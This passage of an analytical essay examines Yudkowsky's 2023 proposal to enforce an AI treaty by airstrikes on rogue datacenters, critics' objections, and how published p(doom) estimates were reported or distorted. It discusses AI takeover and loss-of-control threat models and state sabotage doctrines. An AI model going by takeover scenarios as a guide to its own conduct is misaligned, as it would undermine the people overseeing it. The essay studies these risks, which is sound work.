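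Truthdig concluded that Yudkowsky was making a case for more than eight billion people to be "allowed" to die so that humans could one day travel to the stars. The arithmetic is roughly right, since the world had about eight billion people and a viable population can be small. "Allowed" was the questioner's word, though Yudkowsky accepted it by answering. But Truthdig left out that he thought AGI would kill everyone, so for him the choice was between losing nearly everyone and losing everyone. Truthdig also presented the most deaths he would accept as an outcome he was arguing for.

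But the post is hard to explain away. One reader who had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear first strike still thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. Given his beliefs, he would, and people who think those beliefs are wrong have good reason to be alarmed. A critic can still quote the post fairly by including the question he was answering, mentioning that he deleted the post, and saying what he thought the alternative was.

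It also came from Yudkowsky's habit of answering hypothetical questions honestly. He believes in doing so, and joked that he would lose his magic powers if he ever dodged an absurd one. One blogger who agreed with much of the TIME article thought that at least two of Yudkowsky's answers to such questions were wrong as well as unwise. The blogger said he would often have kept quiet in Yudkowsky's place, because some of these questions are meant only to produce a damaging quotation.

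### Lawful force and states that never signed

Yudkowsky's 30 March reply was about the word "violence". He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him that politics rests on force and that writers should be honest about its consequences. He wrote that a treaty with any effect may mean "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war that kills people outright". He said he had stated these consequences partly so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them.

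He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force, using the example of a city council that enforces rules against new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such rules are wrong, and admits that the police back them with force. But he argued that someone who shoots a councillor harms society, and misuses language if they then call the councillor the violent one. Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful force is always good or unlawful force always bad. He mentioned John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery, as someone a person could defend.

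He had drawn the same distinction before the TIME article appeared, so he did not invent it under pressure in March. On 10 February 2023 he complained on Twitter of a campaign to falsely portray people in his field as advocating violence. When readers objected, he explained that by "violence" he meant individuals starting to use force. He also said that he would support police or even military action against laboratories working on superpathogens, and would back a treaty against large training runs.

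Yudkowsky conceded on 30 March that threatening these things and then not having to do them was "not very morally distinct" from doing them, though he thought Orwell, who cared more about the actual number of dead, had a point. Shapira defends the proposal by saying that nobody gets hurt in most of its possible futures, but that defence is weaker than it seems on Yudkowsky's own view.

A harder objection is that an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty does not look much like law enforcement, since police act against people who are subject to the law. Yudkowsky agreed on 31 March that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance that announced its readiness to strike an outsider would be doing something "extraordinary". But he thought a plan that required every country to join voluntarily was impossible. He didn't expect anyone to adopt his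 own plan either, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. A commenter on the forum copy of the TIME article thought Israel had been right to attack, but denied that the strike was a precedent, because no treaty had authorized it and it was illegal under international law. The commenter added that even when experts feared nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, nobody signed a treaty to bomb anyone who seemed to have a reactor.

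The commenter has the stronger argument. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it was attacking Iraq, which had. Osirak shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility without starting a larger war, which helps Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support calling such force lawful. His distinction refutes the charge that he was encouraging private attacks, but critics are right that the passage proposed preventive war against states that had broken no promise.

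The effective altruist who imagined the Chinese ultimatum also made a moral version of this point. Suppose Uganda, having signed nothing, began training an AI to find a cure for a disease that was killing its people. Foreign governments would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. Yudkowsky's biology exception might have covered this project, but he was ready to give that exception up. A supporter of the treaty would reply that the danger would reach other countries, so they have a claim too, even though Uganda never consented. The dispute depends on how likely the danger is, and most people who found the proposal outrageous thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did.

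### Alioto against Shapira

This was also John Alioto's main complaint in the April 2026 debate, after Shapira read the enforcement paragraph aloud. Alioto agreed that Yudkowsky had never called for lawless violence and bore no responsibility for the attack on Altman's house. But he objected when Shapira spoke of somebody who "breaks the treaty". If France had not signed and had many GPUs in Paris, he said, the signatories would bomb Paris, even if the chips were only streaming video games. He also said that people work in datacenters and that the article made no exception for civilians.

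Alioto was right about most of the text. The offender in the passage is a country outside the agreement, and Yudkowsky mentioned a GPU cluster without saying what it was for. Two days after publication, he narrowed this to a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth. But Alioto added that any signatory could decide "unilaterally" on the basis of intelligence, and Yudkowsky didn't say how the decision would be made. Yudkowsky also wrote of multinational agreements and allied countries, which makes a lone decision the less natural reading.

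Shapira said that if only the United States and China signed the treaty and then bombed datacenters in France or Russia, he would be sympathetic to calling that lawless and even excessively violent, because two countries would have taken the place of the international order. He thought it was valid to criticize Yudkowsky for not asking for many signatories. This is a substantial concession, because the article required no particular number. Shapira was defending a treaty with broad support, but Yudkowsky's proposal could go ahead without it.

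Alioto then distinguished "violent rhetoric" from a call for violence and wanted Shapira to admit that talk of an airstrike was at least violent rhetoric. Shapira said that any enforced law would then count, and asked about a rule that lets guards shoot a trespasser who is about to blow up infrastructure. Alioto said that was violent rhetoric too, but justified. Shapira called the definition pathological and said he could accept the label if it covered all such laws. By then they agreed about nearly everything Yudkowsky had written and differed over what to call it.

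One practical disagreement remained. Shapira asked Alioto to imagine that world leaders had read the article, been convinced and voted unanimously for the treaty. Alioto still thought the 2023 wording had been a mistake, because no treaty existed when Yudkowsky wrote it. He thought Yudkowsky should have used such language in private, to the president and allied leaders. Yudkowsky's argument about deterrence doesn't fully answer this, because governments can warn one another privately through diplomats. His argument from Orwell does, since he thought the public should know what the policy could involve before supporting it.

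### The complaint about "bombing datacenters"

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published the same month, Yudkowsky wrote that people misquote him as calling for "b*mbing datacenters", and that these were "two words I did not utter". He presumably used the asterisk to keep anyone from quoting the essay as proof that he had said them. He explained that he had only one day to write the TIME article, but thought he had phrased this part carefully. He objected to "bombing" because it suggests a man with a truck bomb who attacks one datacenter in his own country while the others keep running.

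The complaint is correct about the quotation marks. Neither the TIME article nor the two replies he added to it contain the phrase, so anyone who prints it as his words has fabricated a quotation. The complaint is weaker about the verb, because destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it in ordinary English. A journalist who writes that he was willing to have rogue datacenters bombed has told readers nothing false. The harm comes from the details people drop when they change the verb, usually "rogue", the agreement and any sign that governments would be acting.

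He wrote that some opponents protest that he "pretty much said that" and that the difference is unimportant. He answers that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important. This assumes that the people who changed his wording were lying. Plenty of people who say "bombing datacenters" probably think it means the same as what he wrote, and Futurism used the verb in a headline above his exact clause, which someone trying to mislead readers would be unlikely to do. He accuses only some accelerationists of lying, and he may be right about particular people, but the change of verb does not prove it.

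He also says that the original clause is clear out of context. It is clearer than the paraphrases, since "airstrike" rules out private citizens and "rogue" hints that somebody has broken a rule. But nobody could learn from those nine words that there would be a moratorium, or that the target belonged to a country outside it. Accurate quotation doesn't end the argument either, since Alioto had just heard the whole paragraph when he called it violent.

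His case is strongest against the second phrase he complains of, "nuking datacenters", which gets the weapon wrong. He replied that even as a last resort after diplomacy failed, "a conventional missile will do quite well", and called the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the period after the Second World War. He had said much the same in 2023, so anyone repeating the nuclear version in 2026 had had three years to check it.

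The 2026 essay is also a better proposal than the 2023 passage. In it, Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips to build an unmonitored datacenter. Diplomats would first tell North Korea that the United States and China were terrified, and that the datacenter would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would then start a nuclear war, but he would not let the threat of one protect the datacenter. The essay includes the warning, the diplomacy and the use of conventional weapons, while in 2023 he gave most of these details only in his replies. A defender who reads the later version back into the TIME article makes the article seem better than it was, which is what Alioto accused Shapira of doing.

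### The same idea in a strategy paper

A March 2025 paper that also proposed attacks on datacenters got a very different response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, by methods ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacenters. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggested building datacenters far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

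By Alioto's standards, this is worse than Yudkowsky's proposal in one respect, because the attacks would not have to wait for a treaty and so the target might not have broken any rule.

Yet a commenter on LessWrong who works in Washington policy particularly liked that the paper openly included conventional missile attacks. He could not see why people in AI policy treated talk of force as a gaffe. He said national security officials had already stated that they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force, and that in Washington the gaffe would be to call something a major threat and then rule out the military. Another member replied that people had tried to convince him that Yudkowsky's mention of force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, citing mocking Twitter threads as evidence. These were a few people who already took the risk seriously, so their exchange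 is weak evidence of how newspapers or voters would react.

The difference could be due to status. Schmidt has advised the Pentagon and Yudkowsky has no such standing, so readers may accept an idea as strategy from Schmidt that they would dismiss as mania from Yudkowsky. But a third participant in the discussion pointed to differences in the writing. The paper describes a ladder of escalation, with milder steps before the violent ones, whereas the TIME article goes from tracking chips to an airstrike within two sentences. Yudkowsky did not explain how to get the agreement, how to track all the chips or how anyone could be sure that a country was cheating. Readers in government would have looked for those explanations first, and without them had little reason to think he knew how much he was asking.

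The aims differ too. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to go on building AI under the threat of sabotage, while Yudkowsky wanted everyone to stop. An airstrike to keep a rival from getting ahead is a familiar kind of politics, and most readers can follow it without accepting a new belief about the end of the world. The third participant thought that Yudkowsky was too confident of doom, and that the strategic picture looks very different to someone who puts the risk at 20 or even 50 percent.

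## Personal probabilities of doom

How reckless the airstrike proposal looks depends largely on how likely the disaster is. People in AI safety often express that likelihood as a percentage called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster. A Boston programmer seems to have used the term first, in 2009, and Yudkowsky later popularised it, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which draws on a 2023 *New York Times* article.

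Writers define doom differently. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats doom as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons to systems that escape human control. Specialists also use the term "x-risk", or existential risk. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI, while many others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

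### One person, several numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster, meaning that people permanently lose control of their future. She thinks 40 percent of such disasters would end in extinction.

She thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of going wrong if it arrives. She puts the overall chance of disaster at 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5), because she sees only a 60 percent chance that superintelligence arrives. She puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 12 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), because she thinks 40 percent of such disasters would kill everyone. Three newspapers could print 50, 30 and 12 without misquoting her, and their readers would think that she keeps changing her mind or that somebody made a mistake.

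The answer also depends on the deadline. If she thinks half of her 12 percent risk falls before 2050, her estimate for the years until then is 6 percent.

She also has to decide how much weight to give the estimates of people who disagree with her. Suppose she puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent, and colleagues she respects put it at 10 percent on average. If she gives their opinion as much weight as her own, her estimate becomes 20 percent. Forecasters call the 30 percent her independent impression and the 20 percent her all-things-considered view, and both are honest answers to "what do you think?"

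A LessWrong reader did similar arithmetic with real people's estimates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had said on Shapira's podcast that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore made up at least three quarters of his p(doom). The reader's own p(doom) was 60 percent, but the reader put extinction by 2050 at only 10 percent. The reader's p(doom) was five times Buterin's, yet their estimates of extinction by 2050 were nearly the same.

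### Christiano's "50 percent"

In April 2023 Paul Christiano said on the Bankless podcast that there was maybe a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said that "overall" there might be up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. The higher figure includes other kinds of disaster and assumes that human-level AI already exists.

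The podcast's own announcement, Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gave only the 10 to 20 percent. That was no surprise to people who followed the subject, since Astral Codex Ten (2023) had listed him at 10 to 20 percent a month earlier. But Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, a piece for the *Independent*, left out the lower figure altogether. Another 50 percent headline followed in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*

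Two other journalists quoted both figures but wrote different headlines. Bove's (2023) *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* kept the whole range and its outcome, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* kept only the top of the range. Al-Sibai also wrote that all bets are off once AI passes the "human sentience threshold", but Christiano had talked about human-level ability, which a machine could have without being sentient.

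The label "ChatGPT creator" gave Christiano's 50 percent estimate more authority than it deserved. His work on training methods contributed to ChatGPT, but he left OpenAI in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Cuthbertson also took "doom" to mean the destruction of humanity, although he quoted Christiano saying that a lot of things "may feel like AI problems" because they happen very shortly after people build AI. That remark suggests that Christiano's total included troubles other than machines killing people.

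Christiano had already spelled this out. On 27 April, six days before the *Independent* article, he published a post on LessWrong called *My views on "doom"*, largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced the figures:

| Outcome | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
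| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| – through an AI takeover | 22% |
| – through deaths without a takeover | 9% |
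| – in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46 percent is probably what he had rounded to 50-50 on the podcast. Of those 46 points, 26 are for futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. "Doom" was his own word, but few readers of the *Independent*'s headline would have pictured a future in which most people live.

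He also told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. Only the 15 percent had much to do with his research, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate.

In the discussion under the post, he gave a second 50 percent figure, this one for the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it. Given the efforts he expected, he put the chance at 15 percent. Another participant put the chance of disaster above 95 percent if governance failed, but hesitated to estimate how likely that failure was. Someone looking for an alarming number could have quoted the 95 percent without the condition.

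After the US government hired Christiano in 2024, an online table of p(doom) figures still listed him at 50 percent, without his explanation, and cited the *Independent* article as its source. Christiano explained his fears again in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. He expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, meaning better ways to make its goals match human intentions, they will permanently lose control of it. "If that happens then most people could die", he wrote, as Axios reported. An editor would have more trouble turning this statement into a headline figure, because it has two conditions and no number.

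### Hinton's two answers

Hinton's figures vary mostly because some reflect only his own view and others account for other people's opinions. In 2024 he said in a recorded conversation that he thought the risk of the "existential threat" was more than 50 percent, but that he did not say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he estimated the risk at "sort of 10 to 20%".

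Each half of Hinton's statement has been quoted without the other. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the sentence about more than 50 percent and stops there. The site accurately introduces this as a personal estimate, but a reader could not tell from the quotation that Hinton prefers to give a much lower one. The people who left out this qualification agree with him about the danger. Axios gives only the 10 to 20 percent figure and applies it to human extinction.

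There is a case for quoting either of Hinton's estimates. The lower range is the one he chose to defend in public, so a journalist with room for one figure should probably use it. But the higher one is better for counting how many experts independently see a large danger, because agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they have already adjusted their figures toward each other's.

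Geoffrey Hinton's published estimates also differ in the outcome and period they cover. Fortune quoted him as saying that the chance of AI becoming much smarter than people and taking control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". That range is so wide that it may explain why he could add that nearly all experts agree with it. A Guardian article, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, reported his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years.

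On 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's Newsnight, asked him whether he believed there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He answered that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. He also said it would be very foolish to say 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Derbyshire repeated the first part of his answer, he said yes, and she said "Wow... oh my God."

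Hinton was judging another person's number with a double negative, which is a weaker claim than an estimate of his own. The Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网) strengthened the claim in its headline, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), which translates in part as "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering". The article does include his remark that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

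Still, he has become more worried, even though 10 percent was the bottom of his old range. That range was 10 to 20 percent over 30 years, which would come to about 3.5 to 7 percent over the first ten if the yearly risk were constant. The 10 percent he accepted for ten years is higher. By 凤凰网's account of the same interview, he has also moved the catastrophe closer. He used to think it might be 30 to 50 years off, later thought 10 to 20, and now thinks perhaps ten or fewer.

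### Numbers close to 100 percent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is known for a probability of doom of about 99.9 percent. The figure spread through press reports of his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling a superintelligence forever would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion.

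Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent covers a century. At a constant yearly risk, it is equivalent to about 50 percent over ten years. That is still terrifying, but it is close to what Nate Soares said in October 2026, when someone asked him whether humans might be gone in ten years. He answered that, as things looked to him, the chance that "we don't have a decade" was more than 50 percent. The two may see the danger in much the same way, though Yampolskiy sounds nearly certain and Soares sounds unsure. Business Today's headline *‘AI could end humanity in...’* leaves out the time span, so readers have to click to find it.

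Three writers give different figures for Yudkowsky's probability of doom, and none of them quotes him. In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten wrote that he "seems to think" the chance is above 90 percent, while an effective altruist who discussed the TIME article assumed more than 99 percent. Shendruk lists him at more than 95 percent.

Some people attribute a 99.5 percent probability of doom to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The decimal point suggests that he calculated it, but in TIME he gave no percentage when he called everyone's death the most likely result of building a superhuman AI. If the 99.5 percent refers to that statement, it assumes that somebody has built such an AI, as the researcher's 50 percent does in the worked example, and doesn't include how likely he thinks people are to stop in time. A writer who prints the figure should at least give the question he was answering, because without it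 readers can't compare the figure with Hinton's or Christiano's.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an estimate for a vague outcome that has been reported as an estimate for human extinction. Shendruk, who defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, lists his as 10 to 25 percent. The range became known as his p(doom) partly through a tweet by Shapira in October 2023. Amodei had been talking on a podcast about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which included people and states misusing AI. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He did not say either time that everyone would die, and a war or a lasting dictatorship would fit both descriptions.

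### September 2026

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more precise estimate after Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same post he said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he later said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI that improves itself.

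This has an outcome, a deadline and an owner, and reporters still managed to change all three, as well as the number.

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" from the headline. The summary of her article also added "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger had not attached to his figure.
- Shendruk quoted him correctly and then described the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". That is about four years instead of ten. She may have mixed up his "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade".
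- L’Express and 凤凰网 both credited the 10 percent to Coxon.
- Journalists often wrote of a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, this is the chance that AI becomes able to do it, which is higher than the chance that it does. Hubinger's two sentences invite the mistake, because "it" has to refer back to "could kill".

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* merged Hubinger's two sentences into one quotation, which kept his meaning but not his wording. The article also clarified, as many others did not, that the 10 percent was his personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate. The BBC's account, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reposted, fit the "greater than", the deadline and his remark about present models into two sentences.

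A month later Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in India that there was a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). He also argued that the outcome depends on how AI development proceeds. The tabloid does not explain whether his figure already accounts for people changing course.

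### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many critics think these figures aren't worth reporting carefully. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that weather forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, while nobody has any data on AI causing extinction. She also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people without technical training hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate.

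*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most careful version of this case. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the big ones are, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

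Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is almost no evidence of how well they predict rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of telling which is better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The scoring also pushes estimates up, because under some rules a person who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover. They also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment within the AI safety community.

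The thought experiment is about small probabilities, though. People would notice fairly quickly if a forecaster never gave any event less than a 10 percent chance, but not if the forecaster exaggerated only the chance of AI extinction, which is the relevant case for Hubinger.

People who state such numbers usually claim less for them than their critics suppose. Christiano wrote that he gave his numbers to communicate what he believed, and that he had no calibrated model behind them. On this view, a percentage is a clearer way to say "unlikely" or "quite possible". A participant in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that vaguer language has misled people too, because readers who get a cautious range remember its lowest number. He complained that in 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent,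 when by his count more than 80 percent of specialists would have gone above 10 percent for one kind of catastrophe alone. His count relied on private correspondence, so nobody else can check it.

Uncertainty about the risk isn't a reason for optimism either. A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Hinton made the same point when he called 1 percent foolish. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried to be. He reports its founder's view that cutting the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile, since it would save an expected eight million lives. You don't need a p(doom) for that calculation, but you do need to know that the work cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which is no easier to measure.

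Some philosophers try to make the guesswork visible by breaking the question up. For people to survive, at least one of four things has to happen: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance if the ones before it fail gets a p(doom) of about 6 percent (0.5 multiplied by itself four times). Someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent. The result is no more certain than a hunch, but a critic can see which of the four guesses to dispute. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* counters that new data eventually brings everyone to the same answer about asteroids, but people start from different frameworks about AI and no data makes them converge.

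Both sides can be right about different uses of the number. In Walton and Macagno's terms, Hubinger committed himself to a report of his own belief. A headline such as "10% chance of AI killing all humans" turns it into a claim about the world, which he would need evidence to defend. Criticism that the number is baseless is therefore fair to the headline but only partly fair to him. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but passengers who heard it from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. Hubinger leads a safety team, though, and he published the figure to millions of people, so he could have expected them to hear it as an alarm, and he appears to have meant it as one.

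Harford (2026) raises a different worry in *The problem with P(doom)*, that even an accurate forecast may be useless. He tells of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. He wonders whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start the serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

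### How the forecasts have held up

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence against one. If everyone is alive in 2036, a person who put the risk at 0.1 percent will have done only slightly better than Hubinger, who put it at 10 percent. That person gave survival a 99.9 percent chance and Hubinger gave it 90 percent, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. Against Soares's 50 percent, the ratio would be about 2 to 1, which is hardly decisive either.

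The best evidence comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few changed their minds, despite cash incentives for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the high end of the experts' estimates is at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

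Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters had given AI roughly a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The experts had given it about 9 percent, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, were further off. Low estimates of extinction risk that relied on slow progress have therefore lost some of their support, though misjudging the speed of AI doesn't make anyone wrong about its dangers. Large surveys of AI researchers have not found better forecasters, and Shendruk quotes an admission in one survey paper that experts in a subject often predict it poorly.

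Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get around the problem by asking about smaller disasters. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years, and the results might help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. Harford reports that the AI forecasters have so far put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger's probability that everyone will die by 2036 is more than twice their probability that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050.

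## "Everyone dies" as a conditional claim

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a condition but no percentage. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one possible future and want people to choose another. But they also expect people to choose badly, which makes it harder than usual to decide whether a critic who drops the "if" has misrepresented them.

### The claim and the prediction

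The book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shortens a sentence that Kraus (2025) quotes in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. "It" is an artificial superintelligence, and "anyone" is any company or group on the planet. The title leaves out two conditions in the full sentence. The builders must be "using anything remotely like current techniques" and working from something like the present understanding of AI. The claim is that if a superintelligence is built under those conditions, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

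The limits matter because the authors don't think superintelligence has to be fatal. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel reports that Yudkowsky told her people could in principle give it human values, and that humanity needs it to settle another solar system before the sun dies. But he thinks people are a very long way from knowing how to give it those values.

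"Anyone", on the other hand, is literal. MIRI (2025) imagined a world in which a single project under tight international control did all the advanced work and every other project was banned, and concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die". The authors think a careful builder would fail too, not just a reckless company or a hostile government.

A conditional claim can be true even if its condition is never met. "If you jump off that roof, you will die" is true of millions of people who will never go near the roof. To predict that everyone will die, the authors also have to believe that somebody will build superintelligence, and they do. Kraus quotes their view that it "will predictably be developed at some point", which they base on the plans and profit motives of AI companies, the prospect of AI speeding up AI research, and the absence of any physical law that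 keeps machines less intelligent than brains.

Even that isn't quite enough, because "at some point" could be a century from now, when the methods might be very different. The prediction also requires that somebody builds a superintelligence while people still understand AI about as poorly as they do today. The authors evidently expect this too, or they would have less reason to hurry.

One of these beliefs can be false while the other is true. Someone who expects superintelligence to take a century can reject the prediction and still accept the conditional claim. Someone who expects alignment to be easy rejects the claim, however soon superintelligence arrives. If governments kept anyone from building it, as the authors are campaigning for them to do, the prediction would be wrong but the claim could still be true.

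### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky himself left out the "if" in an online post on 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He said it was obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and he called survival "unattainable".

He also wrote that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". These figures were rounded, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would double the chance and still leave it at zero to the nearest whole number. He pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the bottom, where even a large effort raises it very little. One reader thought he meant only that people should accept that they probably won't survive, while another wondered whether the zeros were an exaggeration for April Fool's Day.

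The date gave people a way to dismiss the post. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* considered whether it was a joke and concluded that most of it wasn't, since Yudkowsky had said basically the same things on other days and had talked a lot about dying with dignity in late 2021. Only the announcement of a new MIRI strategy might have been in fun. *Play to your outs* objected to the post's attitude. A good player of the card game Magic may know that most games from a bad position are lost, but keeps watching for the draw that could still win.

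So a critic who quotes the post as a prediction of extinction has not left out a condition, and needs only to mention the date. The unconditional wording fits what Yudkowsky believed then. In 2021 he had said that Earth "was never going to go down" the route of shutting down progress in computing worldwide. That left only the technical problem, which he did not think anyone would solve in time.

He and his colleagues later became a little less sure that nobody could stop smarter-than-human AI from being built. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described "a glimmer of hope" in the public discussion that followed ChatGPT. It now seemed more likely to MIRI that governments could hold off development, though public opinion would have to shift further first, and MIRI had made policy one of its objectives. Quoting "survival is unattainable" as MIRI's present position is therefore out of date.

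### Laughter at the White House

By the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky was stating the claim with its condition, in the TIME article that also contained the airstrike sentence. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, about the claim the day after the article appeared.

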